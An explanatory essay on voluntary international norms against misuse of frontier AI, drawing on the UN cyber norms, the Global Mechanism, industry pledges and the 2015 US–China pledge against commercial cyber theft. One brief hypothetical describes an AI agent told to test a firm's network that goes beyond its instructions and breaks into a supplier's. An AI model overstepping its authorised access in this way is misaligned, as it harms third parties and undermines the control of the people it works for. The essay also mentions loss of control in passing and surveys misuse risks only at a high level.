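# Voluntary international norms and shared definitions for misuse of frontier AI

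## What voluntary norms are and how they could restrain misuse of AI

A voluntary international norm is a publicly stated expectation of conduct that states or companies accept without legal obligation. Governments have tried to write such norms for areas including cyber operations, missiles and private security firms. They are now discussing norms against the misuse of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Nearly all of these systems are built by private companies, which are mostly based in a few countries but have customers worldwide.

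Suppose a criminal in one country uses a model built by a company in a second country to shut down hospitals in a third. The three governments have so far agreed on very little about who should do what. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) calls international responses to AI "overwhelmingly non-binding", and many states take no part even in those. He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the wealthy members of the G7, belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred, roughly half of all states, belonged to none.

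### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes misuse from malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. It classes loss of control, where a system comes to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a malfunction. For example, it is misuse if a criminal orders an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) to wipe a hospital's patient records, but a malfunction if the hospital's own scheduling software wipes them through an error.

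Some cases fall between the categories. Suppose a firm tells an agent to test the firm's own network, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and breaks into a supplier's. Nobody meant any harm, but the supplier can't tell the break-in from a crime until somebody produces the instructions. Bengio and colleagues accept that their categories overlap, and governments disagree about where to draw the line.

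Uplift, a related idea, is the extra ability to cause harm that an AI system gives a user beyond what the user could do without it. A fraudster who has a chatbot correct his spelling gets a little uplift. Researchers measure uplift by giving two groups the same task, one with the model and one with, for example, only the internet, and comparing the results. They mostly can't test uplift for weapons directly because the experiment might break national law or a weapons treaty, so they substitute harmless tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

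Governments worry most about four uses of AI. The findings below come from Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025. Models have improved quickly since then, so it is safer to treat the findings as a lower bound on what models can do now.

- **Cyberattack.** In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. That is the company's own figure, and Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall.
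- **Biological and chemical weapons.** OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting is some distance from a weapon, and some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and laboratory skill would still stop most novices. Several developers nonetheless added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help one. Chemical risks have had less testing.
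- **Fraud.** In one study listeners took an AI copy of a voice for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. Nobody has good figures on how often criminals exploit this, partly because victims are embarrassed to report it.
- **Manipulation.** In an experiment with 1,242 people, talking to an AI system shifted beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, against 9 for talking to another person. Trivia is a soft target, and evidence of large effects outside the laboratory was thin.

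Cyber risk has prompted more government action than any other AI risk. Chesterman reports that it has led the Trump administration to provide for official scrutiny of frontier models before release, although the scheme is voluntary and the benchmarking is classified.

How a model is released also matters for any rule. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output), so anyone can run or alter it. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring. If the criminal in the hospital case used such a model, the second country may have no company that could stop him.

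### Treaties, norms and their neighbours

Governments have several instruments for a case like this. Under a treaty, the three states would accept legal duties, such as prosecuting the attacker and handing over evidence, and a state that refused would be breaking international law. A voluntary norm could cover the same conduct, but a government that ignored it would be breaking a promise rather than the law. A technical standard is narrower. It specifies how to do or measure something, such as how to test a model for hacking skill or which records a provider should keep, and companies can adopt it without involving diplomats. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or a list of contacts, gives the victim's officials someone to call during the attack and makes them less likely to mistake a gang for a government, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop the attack.

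The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the usual reason for relying on voluntary norms instead of treaties: negotiating and ratifying a treaty is slow, and for many AI issues it will be impossible in the short and medium term. It predicts that non-binding agreements will come first, and that some will later become law while others stay voluntary.

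The word "norm" is used in more than one way. Political scientists generally follow Peter Katzenstein, who defined norms as "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". Maurer and Healey (2016) point out that a law everyone ignores is not a norm under this definition. They add that diplomats in cybersecurity talks use the word slightly differently, for written commitments that they call voluntary. Such commitments may or may not describe what anyone really expects. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned against confusing the two uses, because announcing a rule does not create a norm, which exists only when some relevant group holds the expectation. A signed declaration against AI misuse therefore proposes a norm but may fail to establish it.

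### How an expectation takes hold

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how candidate norms succeed, dividing the process into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, for example, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medics as spoils of war. In the second stage, the cascade, other states imitate the early adopters because they feel pressure to conform, want to look legitimate, or their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the third, internalisation, people stop arguing about the rule, and few governments now debate, for instance, whether women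 should vote.

A tipping point separates the first stage from the second. The studies they reviewed rarely place it before about a third of states have adopted the norm. It took from 1848 to 1930 for 20 states to adopt women's suffrage, and then 48 more followed in 20 years. The campaign against landmines moved much faster. In May 1997, 60 states supported it, and by their count 124 had accepted the treaty that December.

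An AI norm would need more than the support of a third of the world's states. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that it would also need the critical states, meaning those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical to banning landmines because they made them, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. By the same reasoning, the critical states for frontier AI are the few that host the leading companies. However, the bans on landmines and cluster munitions spread although the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and Margarita Petrova argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm take off when campaigners and leading states are pushing for it. These bans are only partly comparable to an AI norm, because a small state could reduce the number of mines in the world by destroying its own, but a small state without an AI company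 has no say over what frontier models will do or who may use them. It can still help by refusing to shelter people who misuse them.

The theory also has acknowledged limits. It does not explain why tipping happens or predict when it will, and many emerging norms never get that far. Hollis and Finnemore (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, add that most research has followed single, clearly worded norms whose promoters knew what they wanted. They argue that where technology changes fast, governments' preferences shift during negotiations, and failure "may even be the dominant outcome". They were writing about cybersecurity, but AI seems unlikely to be easier.

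### How a promise without penalties could change conduct

Suppose all three states in the hospital example had publicly accepted that governments should not use AI systems to disrupt medical services or knowingly let others do so from their territory. No court could enforce this norm. What would be different?

Everyone would know in advance what the victim was going to ask for. The government hosting the criminal could still refuse to help, but it would have to explain itself, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat such explanations as the main evidence that a norm exists. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet it felt obliged to justify keeping mines in South Korea. Refusing would also be harder than before, because other governments could now accuse it of bad faith as well as unfriendliness. The victim would have grounds to respond, for example by expelling diplomats or imposing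 sanctions, and could ask its allies to join in without first persuading them that a rule existed. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of Iraq after the Gulf War, where established rules on chemical and biological weapons helped states coordinate sanctions and inspections.

The last way a voluntary norm can restrain misuse is through national law. Neither the criminal nor the company signed the norm, so its wording binds them only if legislators copy it into statute. Non-binding texts have grown into law before. Chesterman notes that the architects of modern human rights norms deliberately began with commitments that were broad in membership and shallow in obligation.

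Sceptics reply that states sign only commitments that don't restrict what they plan to do. A government with no plans to attack hospitals gives up nothing by promising not to, and a government that has such plans will refuse to sign or insist on wording it can accept. Chesterman's account of the talks on autonomous weapons supports this view. States with more capacity to deploy the weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The landmine example also helps the sceptics' case, since the United States explained itself but kept the mines.

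I think the sceptic is right about most pledges on the day of signing. What matters is whether a pledge still holds later, when breaking it has become attractive, and a simple calculation helps here. A state that weighs only costs and benefits keeps its pledge when

gain from a breach < chance of attribution × cost that follows

Attribution means establishing, and usually stating publicly, who was responsible. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the state gains 10 units from a breach. Under a precise rule, the chance of attribution is 40 per cent, and the state loses 40 units if the breach is attributed to it.

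| Wording of the rule | Chance of attribution | Cost that follows | Expected cost | Against a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 40% | 40 | 16 | Keeps the pledge |
| Vague, attribution suffers | 30% | 40 | 12 | Keeps the pledge |
| Vague, response suffers | 40% | 28 | 11.2 | Keeps the pledge |
| Vague, both suffer | 30% | 28 | 8.4 | Breaks the pledge |

A vague definition tends to produce the bottom row of the table because it weakens both factors at once, and the norm fails only when both are weakened. If the states had promised only to avoid "irresponsible uses of AI", the accused government could admit every fact and still deny a breach. Investigators would be less sure what they had to prove, and a victim expecting that denial would have less reason to name anyone in public. Its allies, unsure whether anybody had broken a rule, would have less reason to join sanctions.

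The gain on the left-hand side can also change. If better models doubled it to 20, with the other numbers unchanged, even the precise rule would fail unless the chance of attribution rose above 50 per cent. As with autonomous weapons, the more a state can do with a technology, the more it gives up by promising not to use it.

Real governments do not calculate this neatly. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whom Maarten Van Horenbeeck quotes, thought that people follow norms more by trial and error than by detailed calculation, though he also defined a norm partly by how often others punish those they see breaking it. Once a state has internalised a rule, it follows the rule without calculating. But no norm on AI misuse is close to that stage, so for now the calculation is a fair guide to how states behave.

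Attribution is harder when the attacker is a private criminal, as in the hospital case. The state then breaks its pledge by knowingly letting him carry on, so the victim must prove both who he is and that his government knew. Suppose the victim has a 60 per cent chance of identifying him and, if it does, an even chance of showing that his government knew. The chance of attribution is then 30 per cent. If attribution would mean a loss of 40 for the state, its expected loss is 12, and the pledge just holds. If he instead runs an open-weight model on his own machines, no company has records of what he typed. Suppose this cuts the chance of identifying him to 40 per cent. The expected loss drops to 8 and the pledge fails. Chesterman wants minimal transparency rules, so that others can trace what an AI system does back to a person, company or state. Such rules could raise the chance of attribution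 considerably for models that companies host, but it is not clear who would carry them out for weights that people have already downloaded.

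## The United Nations norms for state conduct in cyberspace

Governments have already made a promise much like the one in the hospital example. In 2015, experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should use information and communications technologies (ICTs). The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms that December without a vote. They are probably the nearest precedent for a norm on AI misuse, because private companies own most of the networks and write most of the software involved.

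### Information security or cybersecurity

According to Digital Watch's guide to the talks, *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. Russia hoped for an eventual treaty, but the United States saw no need for one. In 2004 the UN convened a Group of Governmental Experts, a small panel with one expert from each selected government, which can issue findings only if all its members agree. The 15 experts gave up in 2005 without a report because they could not agree on how to describe military uses of ICTs, or on whether to discuss the content of information as well as the systems that carry it.

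States have never resolved their dispute over content. Russia and China prefer the term "information security", which for them includes harm done by information itself. In 2011, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct under which states would help one another curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's political stability. Western governments use "cybersecurity" more narrowly, to mean protecting networks, devices and data from intrusion and disruption.

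Suppose a news site hosted in one country publishes a true report that a minister in another has taken bribes. A Western official would see no security incident, because nobody has broken into anything. The minister's government could use the broader definition to call the report an information attack and ask the host country to take it down. Western states therefore refused to sign anything that might seem to endorse censorship. Their own position is not entirely consistent, since they also complain about foreign disinformation, which is a matter of content.

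The drafters avoided the problem by writing about "ICTs" and their "use" and defining neither information security nor cybersecurity. A Russian diplomat could read "malicious use of ICTs" to include propaganda, while an American could read it to exclude propaganda. Hollis and Finnemore observe that parties can accept one norm for different reasons, but here the parties gave the same words different meanings, which is a weaker kind of agreement.

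Delegations later tried to write a common terminology. Digital Watch reports that this was contentious when a new working group began in 2021, and that the argument largely ended when states agreed to share their national terms with one another instead. Both vocabularies are still in use. NAMIB, a Russian association, describes a UN meeting of July 2026 as a discussion of "international information security" in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes the same meeting as one about cybersecurity in *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026).

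### The eleven norms of 2015

After the failure of 2005, a new group produced a short consensus report in 2010. The members of the group that reported in 2013 went much further on law, accepting that international law, "and in particular the Charter of the United Nations", applies to states' use of ICTs. They also affirmed each state's sovereignty over the ICT infrastructure on its territory, a priority for Russia and China, and the duty to respect human rights, which mattered more to Western governments. They did not work out how the law applies, for example when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack that entitles the victim to fight back.

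The 2015 group's report, known by its document number A/70/174, added the list of norms. (In the same year the United States and China made a separate pledge against commercial cyber theft.) In brief, states should:

1. cooperate to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure;
2. consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is;
3. not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs;
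4. consider how best to exchange information and prosecute terrorist and criminal uses of ICTs;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
6. not damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack;
9. take reasonable steps to secure supply chains and prevent the spread of malicious tools;
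10. encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities;
11. not harm other states' emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

The experts added that the norms do not forbid anything that international law otherwise permits. This qualification made the list much easier to accept, and it also appears in the most important norm.

**Critical infrastructure.** A state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. The norm does not define critical infrastructure, and the expert group of 2021 confirmed that each state decides for itself what to include, giving health care and energy as examples. A victim can therefore add to the list, but a potential attacker may not know in advance what is on it. The reference to international law is a bigger loophole. If the norm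 covers only acts that are already unlawful, a government can avoid it by arguing that its act was lawful, and governments disagree about what the law forbids short of war. The norm also allows attacks on some power stations during a war, because the law allows them.

States should not "knowingly allow" others to use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts", a legal term for a state's breaches of its international obligations. A ransomware gang acting for itself commits a crime, but not usually an internationally wrongful act, so on a strict reading the norm would not cover the criminal in the hospital example. Most governments that invoke the norm read it more broadly. "Knowingly" is also hard to prove, because a government can say that it did not know. The 2021 experts tried to limit this excuse. They expected a state that learns of such activity, or is notified of it in good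 faith, to take reasonable steps within its capacity, but they did not expect it to monitor everything on its territory. A state that hosts an AI company would face similar questions about what it knew of misuse by the company's foreign customers.

CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion piece of March 2026, applies the norm to the fraud compounds of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. These have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims worldwide since 2020, and local authorities have apparently tolerated and sometimes protected them. The compounds' locations are known, so "we did not know" is a poor excuse. The author wants the UN to fill the gap in the norm's wording by spelling out how much a state must know before it has to act, and what it must then do. The author also treats the norm as an application of binding law on due diligence,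 which requires a state to take reasonable steps against harm to others arising from its territory. Governments have not collectively gone that far. According to Digital Watch, most recognise due diligence in cyberspace, but they agree that how it applies needs more work.

Under one norm, states should encourage "responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. The UN experts who wrote it did not specify who should receive the reports or how soon. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. Beijing can call this responsible reporting, but Western critics suspect that it lets Chinese intelligence see the flaws before anyone has fixed them. The norm also does not stop a government from keeping a flaw secret for its own use, as the US National Security Agency reportedly did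 for years with a flaw in Windows. After the agency's tool for exploiting that flaw leaked, other attackers built it into the two most damaging cyberattacks of 2017.

**Emergency response teams.** Emergency response teams contain an attack and restore the systems it has hit. Under the norm, others should not attack these teams and a state should not use them to attack, much like Dunant's rule for army medics. This is the clearest of the four norms, but it covers only "authorized" teams, and each state chooses which to authorise. Private firms do much of the work. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) point out in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that companies often share intelligence about an attack before governments know how serious it is. A firm without official status gets no clear protection from the norm.

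### Breakdown, rival groups and a permanent forum

The next expert group, with 25 members, failed in June 2017 because its members could not agree on how international law applies to cyber operations. Western members wanted the report to explain this, including how the rules on self-defence and armed conflict apply. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would legitimise turning cyberspace into a theatre of war. The American expert replied that some states seemed to think they could act there without any limits. The experts in 2013 had been able to agree because they stated only that international law applied and did not explain how.

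In 2018 the General Assembly passed two competing resolutions. The United States sponsored one to set up another expert group, and Russia sponsored one to set up an open-ended working group, which every UN member could join. Many states voted for both. Digital Watch notes that the resolutions that set up the working groups do not fully match the experts' reports and bring in other matters such as propaganda, so the old dispute about content had returned.

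Both groups nonetheless reached consensus in 2021. All UN members could take part in writing the working group's report, so a government could no longer dismiss the norms as the work of a small panel. The expert group wrote several paragraphs of explanation for each norm, including the guidance on territory described above.

A second open-ended working group met from 2021 to 2025. Forty states had proposed a permanent UN forum in 2020, and the group spent much of its time on what form one should take. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, reports that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The General Assembly then set up the permanent Global Mechanism through resolution 80/16.

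To reach agreement, delegations postponed most of what divided them. Digital Watch reports that the final text does not mention the law of armed conflict, although most delegations had considered it relevant. The text allows for new norms but recommends none. It also leaves room to discuss binding obligations, which Russia and some other states want and most states oppose.

The Mechanism runs in five-year cycles. All members meet each year for four years, two smaller thematic groups do more detailed work, and a review conference in the fifth year can change how the Mechanism operates. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* welcomes the continuity but warns that a permanent body lacks the deadline that helped earlier groups reach agreement before their mandates ran out. Because the Mechanism decides by consensus, any state can in effect veto a decision.

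### The Global Mechanism and AI in 2026

The first meeting, in March 2026, was mostly about procedure. Within minutes Russia disputed how the UN secretariat had nominated the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Interface's *From launch to delivery* describes a related dispute over whether consensus applies to procedural decisions as well as substantive ones. Some states insist that it applies to both because they fear losing their veto. Delegations also disagreed about who should choose the leaders of the thematic groups and what those groups should discuss. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and others suggested ransomware and critical infrastructure. Iran and Russia wanted every topic to require consensus.

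By the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, López had confirmed that Australia and Egypt would lead the group on emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure, and that Malaysia and the Netherlands would lead the group on capacity building. The session adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027. These steps counted as progress after March, though they do not restrain attackers.

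Delegations discussed AI mainly as a threat. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, records delegations describing it as a "force multiplier". They said it automates the search for vulnerabilities, speeds up attacks, makes convincing phishing possible at scale and lets attackers with fewer resources take part. The EU wanted practical work on AI's implications for cybersecurity. There were also requests not to duplicate other UN talks, including those on AI governance. López also co-chairs one of these, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EU Cyber Direct sees an opportunity in this but concedes that the two sets of talks could easily proceed without influencing each other.

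The existing norms already cover some AI misuse. They concern the use of ICTs with any tool, so a government that ordered an AI agent to disable another country's hospitals would come under the norm on critical infrastructure, just as if it had used human hackers. The words "knowingly" and "intentionally" are harder to apply when an agent picks its own target. EU Cyber Direct similarly argues that autonomy strains norms written for conduct under human direction. The norms would also be of little use against someone who uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, unless that person also attacks a computer system.

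In October the argument moved to the First Committee, where Russia put forward a draft resolution favouring a binding treaty centred on national sovereignty. Most other states did not want such a treaty. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that France and Ukraine attacked the draft, and that Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the Mechanism from outside because it could not do so from within. Russia called its text neutral. At the same session the United States, which hosts most of the leading AI companies, said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence". The thematic groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December.

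### What states have carried out

The most concrete result so far is a directory of contacts, which the UN launched in May 2024. Each participating government names officials whom others can reach during an incident, and the UN secretariat sends test messages to check that the contacts work. Digital Watch reports mixed feedback from states on the directory's use. In 2025 delegations failed to adopt a standard message template, so a request for help may still arrive in a form the recipient does not expect.

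UNIDIR runs a survey in which governments voluntarily report how they are implementing the norms. A country without an incident response team can use it to see what is missing and ask for help. The survey's weakness is that governments report on themselves, so one can describe excellent laws on hacking and leave out what its own intelligence service does.

The working group also drafted a voluntary checklist of practical steps for each of the eleven general norms, which governments had already accepted and which carry no penalty for violations. The group's chair proposed attaching the checklist to its final report in 2025, but several states objected that a universal checklist ignored national, regional and cultural differences. Delegations reworded it but could not agree on it, so they left it for the Mechanism to discuss. Some of the objection may be sincere, since a small state can't copy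 the arrangements of a large one, but a checklist would also have made it easier to see when states failed to follow the norms.

### Attacks that appear to breach the norms

In June 2017 attackers corrupted an update to Ukrainian accounting software and used it to spread NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It hit Ukrainian banks and government offices, then foreign companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. Ngày Nay's *Liên hợp quốc*, a Vietnamese news report, puts the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

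NotPetya looks like a clear breach of the infrastructure norm, yet the White House cited none of the eleven norms when it blamed Russia for the attack. It called the attack reckless and promised consequences, which included sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies and officers. Attribution succeeded after eight months, but the penalties were small compared with the damage.

Volt Typhoon is a harder case for the wording. This is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States and its allies link to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denies involvement.

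The agencies were describing preparation for damage, but the norm covers only activity that damages infrastructure or impairs its operation. On a literal reading, a foreign military could therefore keep access to a water company's network for years without breaking the norm until it turned off the pumps. A ban on gaining access would have covered this preparation, but governments with strong cyber forces, including Western ones, were reluctant to give up such access themselves.

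Critics take cases like these as proof that the norms have failed. One critic, writing in CircleID, says the gap between what states agree and what they do "has never been wider", but offers examples rather than a measurement. Defenders reply that a breach does not abolish a norm and that the reaction to it matters more. They have some evidence that the norms give accusers a shared text to cite. In July 2021, when the EU accused hackers based in China of attacking Microsoft's email servers, it urged Beijing to follow the UN norms and stop the use of its territory for such attacks. In 2022, after an attack on Albanian government networks, the United States accused Iran of disregarding the infrastructure norm and noted that Albania regarded those networks as critical. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran.

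Defenders also point out that Russia and China deny the attacks instead of claiming a right to carry them out. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a denial is easy to make and a government might issue one to protect its spies even if no norm existed. It would be stronger evidence if an accused state admitted the facts and felt obliged to explain why the norm did not apply, as the United States did over its mines in Korea.

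Hollis and Finnemore take a longer view in defending the norms. They treat norms as the product of a continuing social process, in which states keep interpreting a rule and arguing about it long after writing it down. On that view, the accusations against China and Iran could help establish the norms. Meyer hopes that governments will use the Mechanism to call out violations, and as a permanent forum it at least gives them regular opportunities to do so. So far, however, there is much better evidence that the norms have changed what governments say about attacks than that they have reduced the attacks.

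### How companies tried to enter

The eleven norms are addressed to states, but companies find and fix most software flaws, run much of the infrastructure and are often the first to see an attack. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention". Governments would agree not to attack civilian infrastructure or technology companies, and would report flaws to the companies responsible instead of stockpiling them. An independent body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish its evidence. Companies would stay neutral, like Switzerland, defending customers everywhere and refusing to help any government attack them.

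An independent investigator was a good idea, because a government that accuses a rival will always face doubts about its motives. But the proposal asked the strongest cyber powers to give up useful weapons, and none of them took it up. Microsoft's neutrality was also questionable, since it sold software and services to the American military. In April 2018, Microsoft turned to commitments that companies could make without governments. It and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, pledging to protect all their customers and not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises". The signatories did not define "innocent", so a firm could help a military hack a foreign target and maintain that the target was not innocent.

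President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018 for governments, companies and civil society groups to sign. (A separate Paris Call, of November 2026, concerns AI.) Its nine principles include protecting infrastructure, elections and the core systems of the internet. One principle asks signatories to take steps to stop companies "hacking back", that is, attacking those who have attacked them. More than 50 states and several hundred companies and organisations signed early on. The United States did not join until 2021, and Russia and China have not joined. The Paris Call therefore gave companies a place beside governments but lacks two of the states that matter most. Both are present at the UN, where companies struggle to take part.

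Organisations that already have consultative status with the UN can attend the Mechanism's main sessions. Others must apply, and a single state can block them without giving a reason. Hakmeh and Kaspar count 92 applicants in 2026, 50 of them unsuccessful. Russia objected to 43, including universities, think tanks and cybersecurity companies. The chair can consult the objecting states for up to three months but cannot overrule them, and organisations have no formal appeal.

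*Всемирный механизм в действии*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report on the July session, says that European states also rejected some Russian organisations. It gives Moscow's case that participants should be objective and that some applicants had made politicised statements about Russia. Moscow also wants the Mechanism to discuss the "militarisation of the private sector", complaining that large technology firms present themselves as neutral while working as contractors for the armies and intelligence services of their home states. This complaint has some truth and would apply to several AI companies, but it is a reason to question such firms closely, which is harder if they are shut out.

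Outside experts may also be able to contribute through the thematic groups. Canada and like-minded states say the 2025 agreement allows these experts to take part in the groups throughout. Iran says the main sessions' restrictions apply there too, and Russia wants states to approve outside speakers case by case. López has set up a pool of experts for the December meetings. If Russia's view prevails, a single government could exclude the engineers who would have to detect an attack, close the accounts behind it or repair the flaw.

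## The 2015 US–China pledge against commercial cyber theft

In September 2015, two months after the UN experts finished their eleven norms, the United States and China promised each other not to hack companies for commercial secrets. The promise was voluntary, like the UN norms, but much narrower. A private security company had been tracking this kind of hacking for more than two years, so there are figures from before and after the promise.

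### What the two governments promised

President Obama and President Xi Jinping announced the pledge in Washington on 25 September 2015 but signed no treaty. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", which here includes trade secrets and other confidential business information. The pledge applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's foreign ministry published the same clause in English in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). It was unusual for the two sides to share a definition this specific after years of argument at the UN about what "information security" meant.

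The pledge defines prohibited theft by its purpose. If Chinese military hackers copy a turbine design from an American manufacturer and pass it to a Chinese competitor, China breaks the pledge. If they copy a defence contractor's fighter jet plans for China's air force, it doesn't, even though the hackers have again stolen a company's trade secrets. The pledge also doesn't cover reading a foreign minister's email or theft by criminals whom neither government knowingly supports.

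This line suited both governments. Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so he gave up nothing that his government admitted to doing. The pledge also did not cover the extensive other spying by the United States that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had exposed in 2013. China denied commercial theft too, so Xi could agree without admitting to anything. eWeek's *Report Details China's Cyber-Spying Efforts as President Visits U.S* quotes him as saying, days before the summit, that his government would not "in whatever form engage in commercial thefts".

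The drawback is that the purpose of a theft is harder to observe than the theft itself. Investigators can often see which files the hackers copied, but not who reads them afterwards. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, gives the example of navigational technology, which has military and commercial uses. FireEye could not reliably classify such a theft without knowing where the data ended up. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* reports that experts put hacks of private defence contractors in a "gray area" for similar reasons.

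### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

American pressure had been building since February 2013, when the security company Mandiant published evidence that a Chinese army unit, Unit 61398, had stolen from companies for years. China's foreign ministry called such accusations irresponsible and unprofessional. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with this kind of hacking. The New Zealand Herald reports that the alleged victims included solar power firms and steelmakers. The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but prosecutors had shown that they could identify the individuals they held responsible.

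In April 2015, Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and organisations involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. By late August, newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese individuals and companies. Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of legal and security affairs, to Washington. The White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015) lists talks from 9 to 12 September with officials from the Treasury, the FBI and the intelligence agencies, among others.

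Obama kept up the threat after Meng left. On 16 September he called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The White House did not disclose what it had told Meng, but the order of events suggests that Beijing wanted to avoid sanctions around the time of Xi's visit.

In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), the official transcript, Obama says he told Xi that, despite the pledge, he would still use sanctions against hackers where there was proof. He also asked, "are words followed by actions?", a question observers argued about for the next three years.

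### The dialogue, the hotline and the G20

The two governments also set up a way to handle complaints. A Chinese official of ministerial rank would meet the US Attorney General and Secretary of Homeland Security twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, with police and intelligence officials from both sides. They would review how quickly and well each country had answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking. Officials could use a hotline to raise problems with a request to a higher level. For example, if stolen files had passed through a server in Shanghai, the FBI could ask for the server's records and complain to a minister if nobody replied.

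These arrangements were better suited to catching criminals than to checking on governments. Nobody was assigned to inspect either side or rule on whether it had kept the pledge. China's delegation included the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, so an American complaint about state hacking might go to the agency that had done the hacking.

In November, the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, adopted nearly the same words in Turkey. The G20 (2015) communiqué affirms that no country should "conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property", and it keeps the clause about commercial advantage. It drops "knowingly", which in principle makes it harder for a government to plead ignorance. But the leaders added no dialogue, hotline or other way to complain, and the wording apparently had little effect on behaviour. A later briefing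 note to G20 leaders, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, concludes that the threat is "more significant than ever".

### FireEye's count

FireEye's June 2016 study reviewed the activity of 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. The data came from FireEye's investigations of hacked organisations, its monitoring service and its detection products. FireEye counted a "compromise" when a group entered a victim's network from outside, and it plotted how many compromises were active in each month from February 2013 to May 2016. Its analysts inferred who was behind each one from clues such as the tools used, the language settings in the software, the hackers' working hours and their choice of targets, and admitted that they never had a "smoking gun".

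They found 262 compromises, 182 of them in American networks and 80 in 25 other countries. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives figures for the monthly graph: more than 70 in April 2014, but fewer than five in May 2016. That is a fall of over 90 per cent. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. Between September 2015 and June 2016, it saw 13 break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. (The two figures are not quite comparable, since other groups were still busy in Russia and Asia.)

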